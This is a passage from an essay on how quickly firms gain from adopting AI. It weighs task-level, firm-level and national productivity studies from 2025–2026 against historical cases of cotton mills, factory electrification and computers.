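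The main estimate compares 10 banks that mentioned such a term with 36 that did not. In the event study, return on assets moves from 0.10 percentage points below the comparison group in the quarter before the first mention to 0.30 points above it in the quarter of the mention. The average bank in the data earns about 1.2% on its assets, so the gain would equal a third of a normal year's return, in a single quarter and from a technology the bank had only just mentioned. The jump is also in the opposite direction from the headline result. Kikuchi interprets the jump as the upturn of a J-curve. A simpler explanation is that banks write their filings after the quarter ends, already knowing the results, and may prefer to talk about AI when the results are good. The study therefore adds little to the case for a dip after adoption.

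### What the dip means for rivals

Some researchers find no dip after adoption. Rice and Guerrini cite an estimate that AI adoption raised labour productivity at European firms by about 4%. Where output does fall, the adopter is a weaker competitor until output recovers.

How much adoption weakens a firm depends on which estimate applies. A TFP loss of 1.33% raises the cost of each unit by about the same percentage. The average S&P 500 company keeps about $12 of every $100 in revenue as profit, so a cost increase of that size would take a little over $1 of the $12, which rivals would hardly notice. But the marginal adopters in the factory study had an estimated loss of about $11 million in profit per standard deviation of AI use, as much as the average factory earns in a year. A competitor could win customers from such a plant just by continuing to deliver on time.

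Large companies can offset some of these losses with gains at other plants. McElheran and colleagues found that when a company used AI at some of its plants, labour productivity at its other plants rose by about 40%, though this estimate needs the same caution as the 44% figure. A rival would therefore find the company as a whole less weakened than the figures for a single plant suggest.

Losses also varied with the firm's strategy. In the comparison of 2012 with 2017, firms that put more weight on entering new markets had much smaller losses, about 1% instead of 2.5% for a firm one standard deviation above average on that measure. Firms that competed on low prices saw no such reduction. An adopter that plans to undercut its rivals is therefore likely to bear the full loss before it can afford to lower its prices.

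An old manufacturer whose main competitor is another old manufacturer probably has years before that competitor's AI becomes a threat. It may have less time if the competitor is a young firm, whose productivity may not dip after adopting AI. The old manufacturer would still face a deeper dip when it followed.

A firm that adopts AI only because a rival has done so may also lose more than the rival did. It would not have adopted for the gains alone, so it resembles the marginal adopters more than the enthusiasts, whose plants showed no loss. Its losses would probably be larger than those of the marginal adopters, because they had the expertise and a firm in a hurry may not. Managers who expect this have a reason to adopt more slowly, even while a competitor is pulling ahead.

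## How large the gains are so far

Even a firm that avoids the early losses may gain much less from AI than the best-known experiments suggest. Those experiments measure one task, such as answering customers' questions, but competitors are affected only by gains that change the firm's prices, products or sales. Gains on single tasks are often 15% or more, while most estimates for whole firms are below 5%.

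### Experiments on single tasks

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support employees at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Staff with the assistant resolved 14–15% more problems an hour. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026, Alex Imas reports that less experienced staff gained 30–35% and the most skilled gained very little.

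*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three field experiments in programming. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave a randomly chosen group of developers a tool that suggests the next lines of code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Some of the extra activity was probably trial and error. According to Imas, the share of builds (the step that turns code into a program that can run) that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points.

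These results are for older models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) note in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that most published estimates, typically gains of 15–50%, come from early code-completion tools and chatbots.

Not all the early results were good. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The sample is small and the tools are out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with estimates based on people's impressions.

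### From a task to a firm

Completing 26% more tasks in the same time means spending about 21% less time on each, since 1 divided by 1.26 is 0.79. The benefit to a firm depends on how much of its work the task makes up.

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them, or 20%, writing to customers. An AI tool that cuts the writing time by 25% saves 2 hours, or 5% of the week. If the handler then spends 45 minutes reading and correcting the drafts, the saving drops to 1 hour and 15 minutes, about 3% of the week. The handler still may not close more claims, because many are waiting for a builder's estimate rather than a letter.

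Claims handlers are also only part of an insurer's staff. If they account for 15% of the wage bill, saving 3% of their time is worth less than 0.5% of wages, and the insurer gets that money only if it employs fewer handlers or gives each of them more claims. Insurers pay out most of their premiums on claims, so the effect on the price of a policy would be even smaller.

A better model raises these numbers only up to a point. If the tool wrote every letter instantly and without mistakes, the handler would save 8 hours and could handle at most 25% more claims. To gain more, the insurer would have to use AI for more of the work. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Imas also summarises, had an unusually large saving because AI replaced most of one step. Two radiologists normally read each scan. Among the 105,934 women in the trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, and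 radiologists found 338 cancers with it, compared with 262 without it. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

Workers can't easily skip checking AI output. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those using GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on tasks the model could do. On tasks beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants working without it, apparently because they trusted its confident but wrong answers.

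Workers may also keep the time they save. In a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, Americans who used generative AI at work thought it saved them 5–6% of their hours. The average across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was about 1.4%. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard checked similar reports against Danish employment records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an effect on hours or earnings of more than 2%. Hours and earnings don't measure output, so these workers may have done more or better work in the same time. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots had about the same wage bills as the others, so they had no labour savings to pass on as lower prices.

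### AI agents in 2026

Agents could change this arithmetic because they take over longer stretches of a job. The largest company study so far, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), covers Microsoft, which offered its engineers two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict how much those who used one in the second week of January would have produced without it. These adopters merged 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than predicted, with a margin of error from about 15% to 34%.

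The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study of Cursor, another AI coding tool, found that the gain disappeared by the third month. The engineers in the newer study already had AI assistants in their code editors, so the 24% gain is on top of whatever those had added.

Microsoft did not assign the agents at random, and engineers who try a new tool in its first weeks may differ from those who never do. To test for this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the same calculation as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and found a difference of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. Developers can also raise their count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers work for Microsoft and acknowledge that it sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI, which came out well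 ahead of Claude Code in their comparison.

A merged pull request is several steps away from a product customers can buy. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. They measured output at each stage, from lines of code to releases, the finished versions published for users.

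| Stage of work | Output after adopting code completion and both kinds of agent, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still review it and decide when to publish it. How much this limits the gain depends on how easily the AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. They estimate this elasticity of substitution at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

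For a single stage, and with equal weight on code and review for simplicity, their kind of model gives

Y = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, C is the amount of code and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI doubles C and people work no more than before, Y rises to 1.21. If AI makes the amount of code unlimited, Y rises only to 1.26. Review is one of the stages that holds output back, so a firm in a hurry could publish more by reviewing less, at the cost of more faults.

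The gains have grown with each generation of tools. Code completion raised releases by 10%, while all the tools combined raised them by 30%. A 30% rise is large, but it may not lead to more sales. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four application marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications rose from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase. The researchers could not tell whether the extra applications were poor or whether customers need more time to find them.

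Fast early work can also slow later work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which 59 computer science students wrote a program with either a coding agent or a chatbot and then had to extend it. Students with agents did better at first but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. Professionals may take more care to understand their code than students do, but most software needs changes for years, so a study that stops at the first version will overstate the gain.

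### Estimates for whole firms

Few researchers have randomly assigned AI to whole firms. One exception in Imas's review is a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, half of whom could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 for advice. On average, the assistant did not measurably change revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well did about 15% better, while those that had been doing badly did 8–10% worse.

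The 4% gain among European firms, which Rice and Guerrini cite against the idea of an early dip, comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which matched surveys of more than 12,000 non-financial firms to company accounts. Because productive firms may adopt more AI, the researchers again used an instrumental variable. They replaced each European firm's own adoption decision with the adoption rate of American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, management and outside finance. By this method, AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs.

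The method assumes that whatever led the American firms to adopt AI affected similar European firms only through AI. If the European firms were also buying better ordinary software, that software may have caused some of the 4% gain. The survey question also covers "big data analytics", and according to Imas the data run from 2019 to 2024, which means much of the technology in the study is older than today's agents.

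Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% gain to capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment and software. A firm can raise labour productivity this way without lowering its cost per unit. Suppose labour makes up two thirds of its costs and capital one third. If the whole gain comes from added capital, a 4% rise in output per worker takes about 12% more capital per worker. That raises total costs by 4% as well, so the cost per unit stays the same. Workers at the adopting firms also earned higher wages, so the gain may leave little room for price cuts.

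Medium and large firms got most of the benefit. Gains also rose with spending on training, software and data, as the theory of complementary investment predicts. According to Imas's summary, each extra percentage point of investment in training added 5.9 percentage points to the productivity gain, and each extra point in software and data added 2.4.

Surveys of managers show smaller gains. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. More than 90% had seen no effect on employment.

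The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the following three years, or less than 0.5% a year. They expected about half of that gain to come from a 0.8% rise in output and the rest from a 0.7% fall in employment. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, of 2.25% over the three years. Most of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

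Finance chiefs in the United States were more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 of them at almost the same time. On average, they thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. The researchers also calculated productivity gains from the finance chiefs' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment. For 2025, these gains were about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

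Baslandze and colleagues think the gap most likely exists because revenue takes time to catch up with improvements that managers can already see. The managers may also be mistaken, as METR's programmers were. Finance chiefs' forecasts of ordinary sales and wage growth are usually close to the later results, according to the same paper, but AI's contribution is harder to judge. If managers at rival firms act on the 3.0% forecast, they are responding to a figure several times larger than the revenue gains so far.

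### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different firms and answer different questions.

| Estimate | Gain in labour productivity | Source of the number | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 4% | Company accounts, with American adoption as the instrument | European adopters outside finance |
| Yotzov and colleagues, past | None at 89% of firms over three years | Executives' recollection of sales per employee | Users and non-users in four countries |
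| Yotzov and colleagues, future | 1.4% over three years | Executives' forecast | The same |
| Baslandze and colleagues, perceived | 1.8% in 2025, 3.0% expected in 2026 | Finance chiefs' own judgement | American firms |
| Baslandze and colleagues, calculated | 0.4–0.8% in 2025 | AI's effect on revenue and jobs, as finance chiefs reported it | American firms |

The European figure is the effect on firms that adopt AI, while the survey by Yotzov and colleagues also includes firms that don't use it. If a third of firms adopt and gain 4%, the average over all firms is about 1.3%. That would be close to the executives' forecast, but it is still hard to reconcile with 89% of them having seen no effect. Managers may be unable to notice a 4% difference that builds up slowly while sales rise and fall for other reasons. An instrumental variable estimate can detect such a difference across thousands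 of firms, but it can also include the effects of something other than AI.

The two American estimates differ mainly in the question asked. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, while the finance chiefs' 1.8% is a general judgement. The 0.4–0.8% calculated using revenue is closer to the answers in the four-country survey.

The studies also seem to disagree on where the gains come from. Baslandze and colleagues found that capital deepening accounted for only a small part, and attributed most of the gain to revenue-based total factor productivity (TFP). Part of the disagreement may come from accounting. Small American firms mostly pay for AI through subscriptions, which count as running costs rather than capital. The researchers divide revenue by labour and capital only, so what a firm gains from a subscription looks like greater efficiency. Higher prices have the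 same effect. Their measure can therefore show larger gains than TFP with all inputs counted, even when a firm is no cheaper to run.

The gains were largest at firms that adopted AI to improve their products or reach customers, and were less closely tied to cutting costs. Babina and colleagues found a similar pattern in older data, which end in 2018. For each standard deviation increase in hiring of AI specialists, firms' sales grew about 20% more over eight years. These firms grew by launching new products, with no gain in sales per worker or TFP.

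For a sense of how much pressure gains of this size create, take the earlier market of ten identical firms, each with revenue of 10 a year. If nine of them gain 0.8%, the firm that holds out loses about 0.07 a year. In the finance chiefs' survey, the median firm had revenue of $46 million and the median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue. At that price, adopting costs the holdout less than 0.01 a year and clearly pays. But testing for three months longer than its rivals costs it only about 0.02, or 0.2% of a year's revenue. Average gains so far are therefore enough to make a cheap tool worth adopting, and too small to make anyone rush. (The $35,000 leaves out the time that staff spend learning to use AI, which may cost more than the software.)

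Average gains can mislead, because one strong competitor is enough to hurt a firm. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, described adoption in August as "widespread but shallow", so a rival that uses AI deeply could be far ahead of the average. However, the deepest adopters among the largest American companies had no clear lead in revenue per employee. One possible reason, according to Yu and colleagues, is that outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff could find AI more attractive.

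### The American economy

If many firms were gaining a lot from AI, national productivity should eventually rise faster. Labour productivity in American business outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The long-run average is about 2%.

Headlines in November gave a higher figure. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the same release, but 3.6% is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% in the quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 1.4% for the second quarter and growth of 2.2% over the year to that quarter. Quarterly rates fluctuate, and the yearly rate had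 hardly changed by the third quarter. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annualised rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably comes from factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they expect it to have large and lasting effects on productivity in time. Their analysis, mostly finished in June 2026, covers only the first months of the agents released this year.

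Industry figures partly support the view that AI has raised productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the rise in productivity since late 2022. Industries that adopted more AI grew faster, but this explained little of the overall change. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, government statisticians tried to isolate AI's contribution. They found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the result weakened when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

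Brynjolfsson reads the national figures differently. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, and in February he noted that output had kept growing strongly while the government cut its count of new jobs by about 403,000, which implies that each worker was producing more than the earlier count suggested. In March Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had been sceptical, reached a similar view. According to Furman's figures, as reported by Imas, productivity had grown 2.8% over the latest year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. Growth has therefore accelerated, and the six-year rate is the highest of any business cycle since 1973 except the one that included the internet boom. Imas, who had earlier seen no sign of AI in the national data, also changed his mind.

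Later figures weakened the case. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a trade paper's report of a Bureau of Labor Statistics release, reports productivity growth of 2.5% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, or 2.1% comparing the two years' averages. Brynjolfsson had also relied on economic growth of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the release shows output of nonfarm businesses growing at 1.5% in that quarter. This is a narrower measure than the whole economy, but the difference is large. Half of Furman's six-year period came before ChatGPT, so something other than generative AI must explain much of the strong growth.

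Building AI can also raise output even if no firm uses it well. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites Furman's estimate that spending on data centres and related investment produced about 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. A construction company that builds a data centre adds to national output whether or not an insurer ever profits from the computers inside. A July 2026 note from the Federal Reserve described the same split, with financial markets reacting strongly to AI news while output and employment showed few signs of a broad change.

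A firm can lose business to rivals that use AI even when national productivity gains are weak. If AI helps one insurer win customers from another, the winner's revenue per employee rises, the loser's falls, and the national total may not change. Some of the 0.4–0.8% gain that finance chiefs attributed to AI in 2025 may be business taken from rivals, since the gains were closely tied to reaching customers and offering better products. Neither the surveys nor the national accounts separate that part from genuine growth.

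## How long cotton mills, electricity and computers took to pay

Economists who expect AI to deliver more than it has so far often point to electricity and computers, which took decades to raise productivity. The comparison goes back to *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David that used the slow electrification of American factories to explain the disappointing productivity gains from computers in the 1980s. If AI follows the same course, a firm has years to test its own system after a rival adopts one.

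However, "decades" can describe either the lag before firms adopt a technology or the lag between adopting it and gaining from it. We cannot tell these apart from national statistics. Suppose 5% of a country's factories buy a new machine each year, and each buyer immediately becomes 10% more productive. After ten years, half the factories have the machine and average productivity is 5% higher. The average would rise by the same amount if every factory bought the machine in the first year and then improved by half a percentage point a year. Only in the first case are factories under pressure to hurry, because those without the machine soon compete with others that are 10% more productive.

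### French cotton mills

French cotton spinning is the best-documented case of slow learning after adoption. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors produced the spinning jenny, the water frame and the mule, which spun many threads at once, while a woman working at home with a spinning wheel spun one. The machines mostly ran on water power and needed close supervision, so spinning moved from homes into mills. By 1806, when the French industry was starting to expand, people across France knew of the machines and local workshops built them, according to Juhász and colleagues. But nobody had a proven way to organise a cotton mill. In a sample of early owners, 62.5% were traders, bankers or commercial employees, and only 10% came from another industry.

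Juhász and colleagues compared revenue per worker, adjusted for prices, in 340 French cotton mills surveyed by Napoleon's officials in 1806 and 528 mills in France's first manufacturing census, which began in 1839. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile (more productive than nine in ten) produced 8.7 times as much per worker as a mill at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2.

Most of the change happened among the least productive mills. The 10th-percentile mill of 1840 produced nearly four times as much per worker as the 10th-percentile mill of 1806, while the 90th-percentile mill produced only about 1.4 times as much. The paper's figure of 82% for the average rise is in logarithms, so a typical mill's output per worker reached about 2.3 times the 1806 level.

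The early mills differed so much because their owners did not yet know which design worked best. A mill had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two mules standing back to back. It also had to carry power to every floor, withstand the machines' vibration and let in daylight, because gas lamps could set cotton dust alight. Juhász and colleagues had floor plans for 59 mills. Those built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later ones mostly had about three storeys and were about twice as long as they were wide. Mills close to that later design were more likely to survive until 1840. The plans come mainly from larger, better-known mills, so the sample probably understates how much owners experimented.

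Owners also had to learn how to pay workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill the whole production line set the pace, and nobody could tell how much each worker had contributed. Some owners paid teams, and others hired entire families as a unit. One historian estimates that the industry took two generations to learn to manage its workers efficiently.

Most of the mills that made the early mistakes closed before correcting them. Only 5% of the 1806 mills were still operating around 1840, compared with 12% of paper mills (over a longer period) and 38% of ironworks. In 1806 the younger half of the mills, those up to about three years old, were 58% more productive than the older half, and the gap was about as large after the researchers allowed for newer machinery. By 1840, when owners knew how to lay out a mill, younger mills had no advantage. In the version they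 published in 2024, Juhász and colleagues therefore attribute much of the later growth to new mills that started with better methods.

Paper mills and ironworks also received new British technology in these decades, but both industries had operated in plants for centuries and could fit a new machine into an existing building. Productivity rose at both good and bad plants. So how long a new technology takes to raise productivity after it is adopted seems to depend on how much of the work has to change.

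This history fits poorly with the idea that competitors must adopt quickly. Juhász and colleagues point out that an owner who can watch others' experiments has a reason to wait. Someone who built a mill in 1800 lost money on mistakes that someone building in 1806 could avoid.

But even a badly organised mill could ruin people spinning at home by underselling them. By one estimate, even the first spinning jenny tripled output per worker. In Britain, the inflation-adjusted price of the finest yarn fell 93% between 1785 and 1800, from 1,091 pence a pound to 76, while mills were still far from their best. The decades that mills took to reach good practice are therefore a poor guide to how soon firms without the technology felt the pressure.

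### Why factories kept their line shafts

Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* An American factory probably first used an electric motor in 1883. In David's account, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, and they reached about half roughly forty years after the first power stations.

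*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electric motors. One steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

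At first, factory owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In 1895, a motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This saved some energy, but energy was only 0.5–3% of a factory's production costs, so halving it would have saved at most 1.5%.

The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. The factory could now run one group while the others stood still. Owners could also add the motors to equipment they already had, which helps explain why group drive remained popular until the 1920s. But the machines still stood in rows under a shaft.

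Unit drive, with a motor on every machine, removed the shafts. Factories could now arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. Buildings could have a single storey and lighter walls, because nothing heavy hung from the ceiling. One department could stop for repairs while the rest kept working. The saving in labour could be large, since moving materials took up more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill, by a 1934 estimate. The United States Government Printing Office found space for 40 more presses in the same building after it electrified.

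David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay in productivity gains from electricity mainly to old plants that still worked. Replacing a usable factory just to get rid of the shafts that carried power to its machines did not pay. Electricity prices fell in real terms from about 1914, and in the 1920s an investment boom gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design for unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, rose by 76% in the 1920s, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

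Electricity was only one cause of this surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and American laws later kept it low. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of higher wages, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, and electricity, which gave them the means. If immigration had ended earlier or later, electricity's "forty years" might have been shorter or longer. David also stresses in *Computer and Dynamo* that such a transition depends on its own history, which is a reason not to apply the figure to AI.

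### The dispute over electricity

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tests whether factories really had to wait so long for gains from electricity. It uses census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas of the United States from 1890 to 1940. Hydroelectric power was cheap, but early power lines could not carry it far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a plant had better access to it. Some industries, such as flour milling, had needed a lot of power before electricity, and others had needed little. If electricity raised productivity, the industries that had needed a lot of power should have pulled ahead of the others more in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant than in counties further away.

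By 1900, being near a power plant had raised labour productivity by 4% in an industry with high power needs (the 75th percentile) relative to one with low needs (the 25th). By 1920 the difference was about 11%, and it stayed there until 1940. The researchers found no such difference in 1880, before factories could use electricity.

When they ignored location and compared only industries, they also reproduced the older result, in which electricity appeared to have no significant effect until 1930. Electricity was slow to help the country because most factories could not buy it cheaply. Factories that could buy it cheaply soon gained from it and reorganised. Within about ten years, the affected industries used more capital per worker, employed relatively fewer craftsmen and had a wider range of occupations. By 1895, about one in ten manufacturing patents already involved electricity, so inventors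 were not holding factories back.

Fiszbein and colleagues therefore agree with David that electricity spread slowly, but they blame its price and supply, not the difficulty of rearranging factories. Their censuses were ten years apart, so the data could miss the temporary fall in output that the J-curve describes. A factory that bought motors in 1896, lost output for two years and recovered by 1899 would look like an immediate success. "Rapid" here means within a decade, which is fast compared with forty years but a long time for a competitor deciding whether to test a system for three more months.

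*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Damron compared each mill before and after it electrified, and used the mills that had not changed their power source to remove general trends. Electrified mills gained about 10% in output per worker and 9% in total factor productivity.

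Steady differences between mills, such as consistently good management, cannot explain this gain, but a new manager who bought motors and made other improvements at the same time could. The estimate also averages over all the years after a mill electrified, so it does not show whether the gain took one year or five.

In a second set of data, Damron traced 1,140 factories in other industries from 1915 to 1920, when the share with electricity rose from 24% to 36%. Revenue per worker rose about 25% more at factories that electrified than at the others, so the gain came within five years. However, the First World War raised prices in those years, more in some industries than in others, so part of the measured gain may have come only from higher prices.

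Damron's other results support David on reorganisation. Cotton mills that ran only on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced about 1% more, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is between different mills, and better-run ones may have been more likely to switch completely. Extra machines and power explain little of the gain. Damron infers that mills moved their machines into a better order, though the reports do not record layouts.

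These gains are too small to explain manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. If electrifying a factory raised its TFP by 9% and did nothing else, moving another 30% of factory power to electricity between 1919 and 1929 would have raised manufacturing TFP by less than 3%. It rose by 76%, and studies that break down national growth by source attribute between a quarter and half of that increase to electricity. The estimates may differ because electricity helped other industries more than cotton spinning, or because it brought gains to every factory, electrified or not, which a comparison between factories misses. The national studies may also attribute to electricity improvements that higher wages and assembly lines caused. In 1912, a steam-powered mill was competing with electrified neighbours whose TFP was about 9% higher, and the faster growth in manufacturing productivity was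 still years away.

Despite a lead of that size, it took about twenty years for nearly all the other mills to electrify, and 17% still used steam in 1926. Damron's evidence suggests that many could not switch earlier. Factories in other industries were more likely to have electricity if they stood within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant or belonged to a corporation, though the difference for corporations was mostly that they had more capital. Cotton mills with water wheels switched more slowly than those with steam engines because their power was already cheap. A mill's productivity had no clear effect on when it switched.

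### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up from the mid-1990s, in large part because of retail chains such as Walmart, and slowed again after 2004. As with electricity, the national figures do not show whether individual firms had to wait for gains.

In a 2003 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt measured how much output grew when 527 large American companies added computers between 1987 and 1994. Computers earned about the same return as a normal investment over one year, but their contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years.

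If computers make up 1% of a company's costs, having 10% more of them raises output by about 0.1% in the first year, which is a normal return. After seven years, the associated gain could be as much as 0.5%. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to companies reorganising around their computers in the meantime. Errors in the data may explain part of it, because a mistake in a company's recorded computer stock distorts a one-year change more than a seven-year change.

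In this study, companies earned a normal return on computers within a year, and the return kept growing, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence that computers took five to seven years to pay off. A competitor that didn't make the same investment would have faced a small disadvantage almost immediately and a much larger one later.

Enterprise software fits the J-curve better. These systems put a company's orders, stock, accounts and staff records into one database, so installing one changes the work of most departments at once. In 2002 Lorin Hitt, D. J. Wu and Xiaoge Zhou published a study of companies that had bought such software. The buyers did better than other companies on many financial measures, but their performance and productivity slowed shortly after installation. The study covered too few later years to show how long recovery took. The best-known extreme case is the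 chocolate maker Hershey, which could not deliver many of its orders in the autumn of 1999 after a hurried installation.

Despite the slowdown, investors valued the buyers more highly relative to their assets. The theory of intangible capital predicts this, though investors may just have been too optimistic. A competitor's board that looked only at the share price would have seen a success to copy while the new system was still causing trouble inside the company.

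### The two lags side by side

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how long 25 technologies took to reach countries around the world after their invention. The table uses the paper's averages, which include poor countries as well as rich ones. Poor countries often waited much longer, so the averages are not estimates for France or the United States.

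| Technology | Years from invention to first use in the average country | Spread in the country studied | Gain at an adopting plant or firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spinning | 130 | France: about 30 to 40 years from the British inventions to large-scale growth | Quick compared with hand spinning, but decades to reach good practice, and most early mills closed first |
| Factory electricity | 47 | United States: about 36 years from the first factory motor to half of factory power | Within ten years near hydroelectric plants, and about 9% in TFP at North Carolina cotton mills |
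| Computers | 14 (personal computers) | No comparable figure | A normal return within a year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years |
| Enterprise software | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | A slowdown soon after installation, and an unknown time to recover |

Countries now start using new technologies much sooner after their invention. Comin and Mestieri found that a technology invented ten years later than another typically reached countries about 10% sooner, and the internet took only six years on average. Poorer countries have been catching up in how early they start using new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them.

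The time from adoption to gain has not followed a similar trend. In both 1806 and the 1990s, it was short where a technology replaced one part of the work and long where everything around it had to change.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the obstacles that slowed electricity's spread do not apply to AI. A firm can subscribe to AI from anywhere with an internet connection, without being near a source of hydropower, raising capital or scrapping a steam engine. In the central banks' survey of executives, about 69% of firms were using AI roughly three years after ChatGPT's release. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that price and supply caused most of electricity's delay, then AI is already past most of the obstacles that electricity took forty years to overcome.

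The 69% is not comparable with David's figures, though, because he measured the share of factory power that came from motors, and a factory with one small motor would have added almost nothing to that share. The executives in the survey used AI for less than 4% of a 40-hour week, which is roughly where electricity stood in 1899. The survey ended in January 2026, before this year's agents were in wide use.

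Firms adopting AI do need to reorganise, as factories did when they adopted electricity. An insurer that gives its claims handlers a chatbot for writing letters is like the Taftville mill, which used a new motor to turn its old shafts. The GitHub developers whose code grew much faster than their releases had a similar problem. To gain more, firms have to change what people check, who is responsible for errors and how work moves between departments.

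Such changes should take less time than redesigning a cotton mill. A firm can rewrite its procedures in weeks and go back to the old ones if they fail, whereas a mill owner was stuck with a badly designed building. But the cotton industry also took two generations to learn how to manage its workers, a problem separate from the design of its buildings. For most firms, adopting AI probably falls somewhere between what paper mills did, which was only to install a machine, and what cotton mills did, which was to invent a new way of working.

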